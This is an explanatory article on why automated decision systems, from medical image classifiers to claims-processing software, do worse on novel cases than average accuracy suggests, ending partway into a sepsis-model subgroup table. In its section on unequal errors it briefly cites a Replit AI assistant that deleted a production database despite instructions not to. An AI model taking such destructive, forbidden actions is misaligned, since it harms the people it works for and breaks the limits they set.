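# How reliable automated decision systems are on novel cases compared with familiar ones

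## What makes a case familiar or novel to an automated system

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a case, such as a chest X-ray, a loan application, a benefit claim or a road sign in front of a car. It may be a simple risk score or a language-model agent, a program that uses a text-generating model to carry out a task in several steps. Most such systems learn from past cases for which somebody has recorded the right answer. A case is familiar if it resembles many of those past cases and novel if its kind is rare or absent among them.

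A system can do very well on familiar cases and badly on novel ones. Developers usually publish its average accuracy, the share of all tested cases it gets right, which mostly reflects familiar cases because most tested cases are familiar. Anyone judging a system therefore needs some idea of which cases are novel to it, and these are often not the ones a person would find odd.

### Learning from past cases, testing on held-back ones

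A developer trains a system on records, each of which pairs some inputs, x (such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a form), with an outcome, y (the right answer). A formula called the loss function measures how far the system's answer is from the recorded one, and training gradually adjusts the numbers inside the system to reduce the average loss over the records. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that developers use this average because, although they would like to minimise the expected loss over every case the system could meet, they never have all those cases.

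A system could reach a low loss by memorising its training records, so developers keep some records out of training. They split the records at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists conditions that together make this score a sound estimate of the error on new cases. The test records must have played no part in building the system, there must be enough of them, and they must be drawn independently from the same distribution, meaning that a single unchanging source produces them all.

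Random shuffling makes the test records resemble the training records, so the test score estimates the system's error on further cases of the same mix. This is what a user needs if next month's cases are like last year's. The score offers little guidance for a different mix of cases, and a bigger test set does not help because it only estimates the same error more precisely.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted held-back pictures that followed the same pattern. At least three rules would have sorted them correctly: shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were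 smaller). Testing on pictures from the original source therefore could not show which rule the network had learned. It had learned location, and its performance fell to random guessing on pictures with the stars and moons in other places.

### Cues that hold only in the training data

Training can settle on location, even though people define a star by its shape, because it adjusts the system's numbers in whatever direction lowers the average loss. Suppose a developer has 100 photographs of cows and 100 of camels, with 95 of the cows on grass and 95 of the camels on sand. (The example is standard in this literature, but the numbers are made up.) A rule that looks only at the background gets 190 of the 200 right, so giving weight to the background lowers the loss substantially from the first step. Only ten photographs count against that rule, and nothing in the records indicates that the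 animal's outline matters and the grass is incidental.

A classifier can rely on a misleading input even when another input fully determines the answer. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed this on deliberately easy tasks in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. In one task, a simple classifier had to sort handwritten digits into two groups of five, and the image of the digit fully determined the answer. They added an extra input, a stand-in for background colour, and varied how closely it was associated with the right answer during training. They then reversed the association at test time. Accuracy fell further when the association had been closer in training. They trace the failure to two imbalances, one geometric and one statistical, that the association creates in the training data, and they show that their classifiers ignore the extra input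 when neither imbalance is present. Their proofs cover only linear classifiers, and the evidence for larger networks is experimental.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied pneumonia detection in chest X-rays from three hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Knowing the hospital therefore makes the diagnosis much easier to guess. They measured how well different scores predicted pneumonia using the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on images from the same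 two hospitals that were held back from training, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

A network could also identify the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. As *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, a model may carry information about the hospital without using it, so manipulating the cue gives stronger evidence. Zech and colleagues did this by assembling training sets in which 5% of all images showed pneumonia and varying only how those cases were divided between the two hospitals. When one hospital's pneumonia rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network scored higher on held-back images than when the rates were equal, but the gain did not carry over to images from Indiana. That is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a cue. Still, the networks did significantly worse on outside images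 in only three of five comparisons, so good scores on images from the training hospitals do not always come with poor scores elsewhere.

Models newer than the networks of 2018 still have this problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all the large general-purpose models it tested on images of tissue strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from. Classifiers built on these models tended to confuse one cancer type with another when the images shared a centre, which suggests that they relied on the centre signal. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 such models in which none was fully robust to the difference between centres. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cites a more hopeful result, from an experiment that filtered the hospital signal out of one model's features. The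 AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for recognising the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

Whether a case is novel to a system depends on the rule the system has learned, and people seldom know that rule. A cow on a beach is ordinary to a farmer but can be novel to a system that relies on grass to identify cows. Likewise, an X-ray from Indiana is ordinary to a radiologist but can be novel to a system that relies on signs of which hospital an image came from.

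### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built on and the cases it meets in use. Some notation helps to separate the kinds. Write p(x, y) for how often inputs x and outcome y occur together. Then

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

where p(x) is how often those inputs turn up and p(y|x) is how often y is the right answer when they do.

**A shift in the inputs**, or covariate shift, changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, but the training data included few such images.

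**A shift in the base rate**, which statisticians call label shift or prior probability shift, changes p(y), the share of cases in which the condition is present. It is easier to see when p(x, y) is written as p(y) p(x|y), which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats as equivalent to p(x) p(y|x). Influenza produces about the same cough in January and July, so p(x|y) stays the same, but far fewer people have influenza in July. A cough is then weaker evidence of influenza, and a system trained on January cases will diagnose it too often in summer.

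**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, p(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States, so the right word for the same drink depends on where the speaker lives.

Some of these shifts are easier to detect than others. A change in p(x) is visible in the incoming cases before anyone knows the right answers. The textbook chapter's method is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones; if it cannot, the two sets match. A change in p(y|x) alone does not show up in the inputs. In the chapter's extreme example, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap while the pictures stay the same. An organisation that monitors only its inputs would not notice such a change until the outcomes came in.

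### When the decisive fact has no field

A hypothetical claims office uses a form that records the date of a loss, the amount, and whether the claimant has attached receipts. One claimant has no receipts because she never bought the goods. Another has none because a fire destroyed them, and she encloses a letter from the fire service. An officer who reads the letter can decide the claim, but the automated system has no field for it. If the dates and amounts also match, the system has the same inputs for two claims with different right answers, so any rule based on those inputs must get one of them wrong.

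In most years, few receipts burn, so refusing claims without receipts is nearly always right, and a test on held-out data shows no problem. After a large fire in the district, refusing them is often wrong because many people with valid claims have lost their receipts. The probability of the correct decision given the fields on the form, p(y|x), has shifted even though the rules for paying claims have not changed.

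Shifts of this sort seem to be common in tabular data, where each case is a row and each field is a column. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, compared natural shifts across five tabular datasets and found that changes in p(y|x) were the most prevalent, although research has concentrated on changes in p(x). Five datasets are too few to establish a general rate. Liu and colleagues also found that, on these datasets, training methods designed to withstand distribution shift did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) identifies missing variables as one cause of such shifts. More records with the same columns would not separate the two claimants without receipts, but a new column might.

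### Rare cases and novel cases

How novel a case is to an automated system depends on how well the data used to build the system cover that kind of case. Rare cases, which seldom turn up in use, are often novel as well because records of them are hard to collect, but a case can be rare without being novel or novel without being rare.

The developers of an image classifier might gather 1,000 pictures for each of 1,000 categories, although real photographs are spread much less evenly. An animal that people seldom photograph would then be rare in use but familiar to the system, because it has as many training pictures as any other category. A new product can instead be common in use but novel to the system. *Environment and Distribution Shift* mentions an advertising model that nobody updated after the iPad launched, so the model's data did not include the device even though it soon became widespread.

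Hodge and colleagues also use traffic signs to distinguish two kinds of novel case. A sign that appears in only a few training images is within the conditions the developers planned for, but the system may not have learned it. A Chinese sign is outside those conditions if the car was built for the European market, and it is rare only while the car stays in Europe.

If a kind of case is scarce in the data used to build a system, developers can give each such record more weight. The standard weight is p_use(x) / p_build(x), the frequency of those inputs in use divided by their frequency in the building data. This helps only if p(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the inputs, is the same in use as in the building data. If the kind of case is absent, there are no records to weight, so someone has to collect new cases or the system has to abstain and leave such cases to a person.

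### What the average does with novel cases

Let q be the share of cases that are novel. Then

average accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on familiar cases + q × accuracy on novel cases

Suppose the invented claims office receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 200 are novel, so q is 0.02. Its system is right on 98% of familiar claims and 60% of novel ones. Its officers, working without the system, are right on 95% of familiar claims and 85% of novel ones. The formula gives an overall accuracy of 0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 60% = 97.24% for the system and 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 85% = 94.8% for the officers.

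| | Familiar claims (9,800) | Novel claims (200) | All claims (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 98% right, 196 errors | 60% right, 80 errors | 97.24% right, 276 errors |
| Officers | 95% right, 490 errors | 85% right, 30 errors | 94.8% right, 520 errors |

The system's average accuracy is comfortably higher than the officers', yet it decides 80 of the 200 novel claims wrongly, where the officers would get 30 wrong. These errors barely affect the average because novel claims are only 2% of all claims (q = 2%), so accuracy on them can change it by at most two points. If the system were as accurate on novel claims as on familiar ones, its average would rise from 97.24% to 98%. If it got every novel claim wrong, its average would still be 96.04%, ahead of the officers. The same problem occurs in real evaluations with other groups of cases. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World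 Performance* (2026) notes that average accuracy may be high while accuracy for some subgroups is unacceptably low.

The average also depends on which value of q is used. If the developer's held-back claims all date from before the novel kind appeared, q is zero in the test and the published figure is 98%. If a bad year raises the novel share to 10%, the average falls to 94.2%, although the system's accuracy on each kind of claim is unchanged. In practice the office would not know these inputs so precisely. Novelty comes in degrees, claims are not labelled as novel, and with only 200 novel claims a year, the office would need some time to find out that the system's accuracy on them is 60%.

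## What an accuracy figure counts and leaves out

An average can hide a system's results on a few novel cases even if the test is sound. The test may also have weaknesses, and a headline figure rarely comes with enough detail to find them. *IA per la diagnosi precoce dei tumori del cavo orale*, a report in the Italian newspaper L'Unione Sarda, is a typical example. It gives an overall accuracy of 97.1% for a system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model that told malignant from benign mouth lesions. The University of Sassari coordinated the study, which covered 350 patients at 20 centres in five countries.

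A reader can put six questions to a figure like this, in the following order:

1. Which cases did the developers test?
2. Which cases did they exclude?
3. Who supplied the right answers?
4. What threshold turned the system's score into a decision?
5. What is the margin of error?
6. Which errors count equally?

The order matters because a bad early answer makes the later ones less useful. For example, a narrow margin of error helps little if the accuracy figure comes from the wrong cases.

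### Which cases the test included and excluded

*Evaluation of the Position of Impacted Maxillary Canines on Panoramic Radiographs*, a dental study, tested a model that finds upper canine teeth stuck in the jaw. The model found 98% of them, and 97% of its detections were correct. But every radiograph came from a patient with at least one such tooth. According to the paper, the results therefore describe a preselected group, not screening in an ordinary clinic. Most clinic patients have no impacted canine, and the test did not measure how often the model would raise a false alarm on their radiographs.

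Developers can measure false alarms as well as missed cases by including cases without the condition in the evaluation set. *Emulating Clinical Diagnostic Reasoning for Jaw Cysts with Machine Learning* (2022) trained its models on 855 radiographs that all showed cysts, but 240 of the 384 radiographs in its evaluation set showed none.

Exclusions are harder to spot because the excluded cases do not appear in the total. The Sassari study checked each diagnosis by histology, which means examining tissue under a microscope. Such a test can include only lesions that someone has sampled, so it would normally leave out any that a dentist glanced at and dismissed. Dentists may most want a second opinion on those lesions.

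The invented claims office could make a similar omission. Suppose it tests its system on 10,000 past claims and gets the same 97.24% accuracy, but leaves out another 500 claims because the claimants' appeals are still open. Disputed claims are likely to be difficult. If the system is right on only half of them, its accuracy on all 10,500 is (9,724 + 250) / 10,500, or about 95%. Some cases should be left out of the test, notably those the system saw in training, though these are hard to identify when the system is a language model.

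### Where the right answers come from

Accuracy measures agreement with reference answers that someone has to supply. For the mouth lesions, pathologists supplied them by examining tissue. Offices and courts usually have only their own staff's past decisions to use.

Suppose the claims office uses its officers' past decisions as reference answers for familiar claims. The officers are right on 95% of these and the system on 98%. If each claim has only two possible outcomes and the system's mistakes are independent of the officers', then

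measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

where a is the system's true accuracy and e is the share of reference answers that are wrong. The first term covers claims that both sides get right and the second covers claims that both get wrong, which the test also counts as successes. Here the result is 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%. The system is more accurate than the officers, but the test makes it look worse than they are.

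Errors in the reference answers can also make a system look more accurate than it is. A system that learned from the officers' decisions may have learned their mistakes, so its errors would not be independent of theirs. A system that copied the officers perfectly would score 100% but be right on only 95% of claims. A reader therefore needs to know how often the reference answers are wrong and whether the system learned from the same people who supplied them.

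Grading errors also affect tests of language-model agents. The benchmark τ-bench gives agents a standard set of customer-service tasks and grades them against an answer key. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports errors in its grading. If the key is wrong about a task, an agent that solves it correctly loses the point. In a hypothetical test of 50 tasks with ten wrong answers in the key, an agent that solved every task correctly would score 80%.

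The Princeton researchers found that errors in the answer key especially distorted measures of whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if its answer is marked wrong. When the researchers reran their analysis on tasks without known grading errors, these scores improved for almost every agent. They warn that a faulty key can distort these measures more than it distorts accuracy.

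### The four counts behind the percentage

A system that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A confusion matrix is a table of how many times each of the four happened. The one below is for an imaginary screening test on 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease.

| | Has the disease (100) | Does not have it (9,900) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | 90 true alarms | 990 false alarms | 1,080 |
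| System raises no alarm | 10 missed cases | 8,910 correctly cleared | 8,920 |

Each of the usual measures is a ratio of numbers in this table:

- **Sensitivity**, or recall, is the share of people with the disease for whom the system raises an alarm: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the disease whom it clears: 8,910 / 9,900 = 90%.
- **Positive predictive value**, or precision, is the share of alarms that are right: 90 / 1,080 = 8.3%.
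- **Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are right: (90 + 8,910) / 10,000 = 90%.

If a system misclassifies 10% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all 90%. But when healthy people outnumber sick people 99 to 1, more than nine in ten of its alarms are false, because a tenth of the healthy group is far more people than nine-tenths of the sick group.

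Sensitivities and specificities of about 90% are common in published work. The New Indian Express' *Screening with AI, sharpening with statistics*, an opinion article, gives that as the level in many studies of AI for detecting oral cancer. The article points out that these rates describe a mixed group of people whose diagnosis is already known, and do not tell a health worker whether the person in front of them has the disease. For that, the worker needs the positive predictive value, which depends on the base rate b:

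positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

With sensitivity and specificity still at 90%, half of the alarms are right if the base rate is 10%, and 90% are right if it is 50%. A study that recruits equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers can therefore report a precision of 90% for a system when only 8.3% of its alarms would be right in a screening programme with a base rate of 1%. For half of its alarms to be right in that programme, the system would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

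Accuracy is an even poorer guide when the condition is rare. A program that answered "no" for all 10,000 people in the table would be 99% accurate, nine points above the screening system, but it would never find a case. A published accuracy figure should therefore come with the accuracy of always choosing the most common class, which equals that class's share of the data.

Two systems with the 97.1% accuracy reported for mouth lesions can also make very different kinds of errors. That figure amounts to about ten errors in 350 patients. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the patients had cancer. If all ten errors were missed cancers, the sensitivity would be 90% and the specificity 100%. If all ten were false alarms, the sensitivity would be 100% and the specificity 96%. A doctor would use these two systems differently.

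### The threshold

Most systems first produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the score becomes a yes. Suppose the claims office's system scores every claim from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be invalid, and the office refuses claims that score above a threshold. Of the 10,000 claims, 500 are in fact invalid. (These numbers are invented too, but they fit the 276 errors in the office's earlier results.)

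| Refuse claims scoring above | Invalid claims refused (of 500) | Valid claims refused (of 9,500) | Share of refusals that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 200 | 19 | 91% | 96.81% |
| 80 | 319 | 95 | 77% | 97.24% |
| 50 | 450 | 950 | 32% | 90.00% |

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, although the system is the same in all three rows. A developer can make sensitivity as high as they like by choosing a low enough threshold, so a sensitivity figure means little without the specificity at the same threshold. If the developer chooses the threshold after testing, by taking the one that gave the best result on the test cases, that result will overstate how well the system does on later cases.

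The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold. The three rows of the table become the points (0.2%, 40%), (1%, 63.8%) and (10%, 90%). The curve runs through them from the bottom left corner, where the office refuses nothing, to the top right, where it refuses everything. The area under the curve is the AUC, the ranking probability from the chest X-ray study. Joining the office's points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.93.

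The AUC does not depend on a single threshold, so it is useful for comparing how well two systems rank cases, but it is less useful for judging the decisions an office will make. About 0.86 of the 0.93 area lies to the right of the last point, at thresholds no sensible office would use because it would refuse more than 950 valid claims to catch at most 500 invalid ones. Two systems with the same AUC can differ greatly in the narrow strip on the left that matters to the office. The AUC also does not change with the base rate if the scores within each group stay the same, so it does not show that most alarms will be false.

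Differences in threshold complicate comparisons with people. In the 2022 study of jaw cysts, the system had a sensitivity of 0.56 and a specificity of 0.84 for cysts that do not arise from tooth tissue, compared with 0.44 and 0.95 for ten dental professionals. The system found more of these cysts but raised more false alarms. The same would happen if the professionals lowered their threshold for suspicion, so we can't tell from these figures which of them is better at telling the images apart.

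Systems that locate something in an image need another threshold for how closely their outline must match the expert's. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area both outlines cover divided by the area at least one of them covers. The jaw-cyst study used a fairly lenient minimum of 0.30 for the sensitivities and specificities above. Some of the successes would have been misses under a stricter minimum.

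### The margin of error

Test cases are a sample, and another sample of the same size would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy p measured on n independent cases, the usual 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the mouth lesions, with p = 0.971 and n = 350, the margin is about 1.8 percentage points either way. Halving it would take four times as many patients.

The n in the formula has to be the number of cases the measure uses. If 100 of the 350 patients had cancer and the system found 90 of them, the margin on its sensitivity would be almost 6 points, because the other 250 patients are not used to calculate it. A large study can therefore have a precise overall accuracy but a very imprecise sensitivity. The formula also doesn't account for distribution shift, so the true accuracy at another hospital may easily fall outside the margin.

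### Errors that do not matter equally

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so it can hide a system's failure on one type of case. *AI Failed to Detect Jaw Tumors in Radiographs* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a BMC Oral Health study of a classifier trained to sort panoramic dental radiographs into abscesses, cysts and tumours, using histology reports as the reference. Its accuracy was 96.40% on the training set but 71.1% on 90 held-out cases. It recognised 87.5% of the abscesses, 72.5% of the cysts and none of the tumours.

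Yesil gives percentages and not the size of each class, but the percentages fit a test set of 40 abscesses, 40 cysts and 10 tumours:

| | Cases (inferred) | Correctly classified | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abscesses | 40 | 35 | 87.5% |
| Cysts | 40 | 29 | 72.5% |
| Tumours | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 90 | 64 | 71.1% |

The study also reported balanced accuracy, the plain average of the recall for each class. This was (87.5 + 72.5 + 0) / 3 = 53.3%, against 33.3% for a program that always gives the same answer. Balanced accuracy makes the failure more visible because tumours count for a third of it but only a ninth of ordinary accuracy. If tumours had made up 1% of the test, with the rest split evenly between abscesses and cysts, ordinary accuracy would have risen to about 79% even though the classifier still recognised no tumours, while balanced accuracy would have stayed at 53.3%.

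Ten tumours are too few to show that the classifier would never recognise one. If its true recall were 26%, it would miss ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Even a recall of 26% would be far too low for clinical use.

Yesil blames the shortage of tumours in the data, because two different networks failed on the same disease. The evidence for this is mixed. The second network, which outlined lesions as well as labelling them, found 60% of the tumours and labelled 30% correctly. It did hardly better on cysts, a common class, labelling only 32.5% correctly. Scarcity may well explain the classifier's result, but the second network's poor labelling was not limited to the rare class.

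Errors within a class can also differ in importance. The review *Artificial intelligence for the detection and diagnosis of oral and maxillofacial lesions* compares two types of jaw cyst. Dentists can often treat cysts at the root of an infected tooth conservatively. Odontogenic keratocysts grow more aggressively, destroy more bone and return more often, so missing one is more likely to lead to inadequate treatment. A single recall figure for "cysts" averages over both types.

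Errors by agents that act on their own can differ even more in severity. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton note that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as deleting files. They cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They also reviewed full records of agents' actions on the benchmark τ-bench and found that the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds, which the final score did not distinguish from other failures.

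One remedy is to weight each type of error by how bad it is. At a threshold of 80, the claims office pays 181 invalid claims and refuses 95 valid ones. At 95, it pays 300 invalid claims and refuses 19 valid ones. If paying an invalid claim has a weight of 1 and refusing a valid claim has a weight of c, the totals are 181 + 95c and 300 + 19c, so the higher threshold is better when c is more than about 1.6. An office that thinks refusing a fire victim is twice as bad as paying a false claim should therefore choose the threshold of 95, even though it is less accurate. People can disagree about c, but accuracy counts both errors equally, so publishing only that figure amounts to setting c at 1 without discussion.

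### What developers have to report

The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, which include software for assessing whether people are eligible for public benefits. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used, and information about the training and test data.

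These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as benefits and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Both dates were postponed, largely because the supporting technical standards were behind schedule. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and prescribes no metric, so without those standards a provider has wide discretion over which figure to declare. The provider's duty is to inform the organisation that uses the system, not the public or the person whose claim the system refuses.

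The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before they go on sale. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups of patients as well as overall, but such guidance is not binding. An earlier study, *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had approved. Of these summaries, 93 reported no evaluation at more than one site, and only 17 mentioned performance by demographic subgroup. Manufacturers may have done tests that the summaries omit, and the counts are too old to describe the devices now on sale.

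In its draft voluntary practices for benchmark tests of language models, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items alongside the totals. Princeton University, in its comment on the draft, also asks for the worst outcomes, the spread of failures by severity, and a statement of whether the system is meant to assist a person or to act alone. An accuracy of 90% may be enough for a system that assists a person but inadequate for one that acts alone. With results for individual cases, a reader could build the confusion matrix and look up the rare cases. Medical and welfare records are harder to publish because they concern identifiable people, but a developer can still release the matrix's four counts for each subgroup, site and threshold if the groups are not too small.

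## Testing a system in other places and at later times

A score on randomly held-back records estimates how a system will do on more cases from the same source. A hospital that buys the system needs to know how it does on patients from outside that source, and an office that will use it for two years needs to know how it does on later cases. Testers can learn something about both by choosing which records to hold back by place or date instead of at random.

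### Four ways to hold back test cases

| Records held back | Failures the test can reveal | Failures it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random share | Memorising individual records | Reliance on a cue that holds throughout the source |
| The latest records | Harm from changes in cases, rules or working habits since training | Differences between places |
| All records from some sites | Reliance on signs of a particular hospital, camera or office | Changes over time, if all the records are old |
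| All records from some groups | Recognising people seen in training, or failing on a kind of case absent from it | Problems with any group that nobody thought to define |

One set of wildlife photographs that researchers often use is split by site. The training pictures come from three camera locations and the test pictures from a fourth, so learning the backgrounds at the first three doesn't help a system on the test. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) used a split by date in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They trained a hospital model on patients from January to May 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. Their test could reveal changes in hospital practice over that year, and it included summer months that the training data lacked.

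Splitting by group matters most when one person has several records. If a patient has five X-rays, a random split will often put some in the training set and the rest in the test set. The system may then recognise the patient instead of the disease. Suppose that 40% of the test images come from patients who also have images in the training set, and that the system is right on 99% of those images and 85% of the others. Its score is 0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 85% = 90.6%, but on new patients it will be right only 85% of the time.

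This is an example of leakage, where a system has information during the test that it will not have in use. Leakage can also come from a field that staff fill in only after the decision. A benefit claim's record might include the date of a refusal letter, which predicts refusal perfectly but does not exist when the office has to decide. Splitting the data by date or site does not remove this kind of leak, because later records and other offices' records contain the same field. Testers have to remove everything that was added to each record after the point when the system would have to decide.

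External validation means testing a system on data from a different place, time or organisation than the data used to build it. It is most convincing when people other than the developer do it, because they can also choose a different definition of the right answer.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83 in Epic's own documents and related reports, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

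Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.64, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between this result and Epic's figures.

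The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Their totals imply the following confusion matrix:

| | Sepsis (2,552) | No sepsis (35,903) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right. Doctors catch many cases without help, so Wong and colleagues counted the sepsis patients the model flagged who had not received antibiotics in time. They found 183, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

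Part of the gap comes from the definition of a correct prediction. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains this in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was less useful to hospitals and patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

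This timing was especially important because the original model used antibiotics as a predictor, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and some hours later the patient's record meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that counts this as an early warning gives the model credit for the doctor's suspicion. A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

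Epic disputed the 2021 results. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* quotes a spokesperson who argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The spokesperson also said that the study had left out the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, and that the chosen threshold flagged many patients, which produced more false alarms. Epic denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see its formula and inputs.

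The objection about the threshold is fair for the number of alerts, but it does not explain the AUC, which covers every threshold. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. Tuning is harder to assess, but Dutta and colleagues describe the first version as a regression with fixed coefficients, so a hospital could choose the threshold and who receives the alerts, but neither choice would improve how the model ranks patients. The alerts for the 183 patients are a benefit if staff would have acted on them, and a hospital has to weigh that benefit against thousands of false alerts.

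Results from one health system can't show how the Epic sepsis model performs everywhere. A later comparison covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

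### The revised model at several hospitals

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Unlike the first, it uses an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new model to their own data. To compare the sites, they set each threshold so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases.

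| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Share of alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The revised model did better at every site than the original, whose AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The range Epic gave for the revised model, 0.83 to 0.86, also held up fairly well. But the right threshold varied so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's. With MetroHealth's threshold of 35, the model would find well under 60% of the cases at Michigan, where the researchers had to lower the threshold to 14.

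An exclusion also affects how to read the last column of the table. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, so they had to leave out anyone who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. If the model gives no usable warning for these patients, it finds 60% of the remaining 69.9% of sepsis cases at Michigan, or about 42% of the total.

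The way testers count predictions also affects the result. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the revised model without local tuning on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026 preprint). They first followed the common practice of giving each stay one score. This was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one.

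They then checked at each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Hourly checks are closer to what a ward nurse experiences, since an alert on Monday is useless if the patient develops sepsis on Friday. The size of the drop depends on the method, however. Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions over eight hours, for a locally trained version of the model, and found an AUC of 0.84.

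### Results for subgroups

The average from an external validation can also hide differences between groups of patients. Tuttle and colleagues found that AUCs were similar for men and women but differed greatly by age. All the results below use Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
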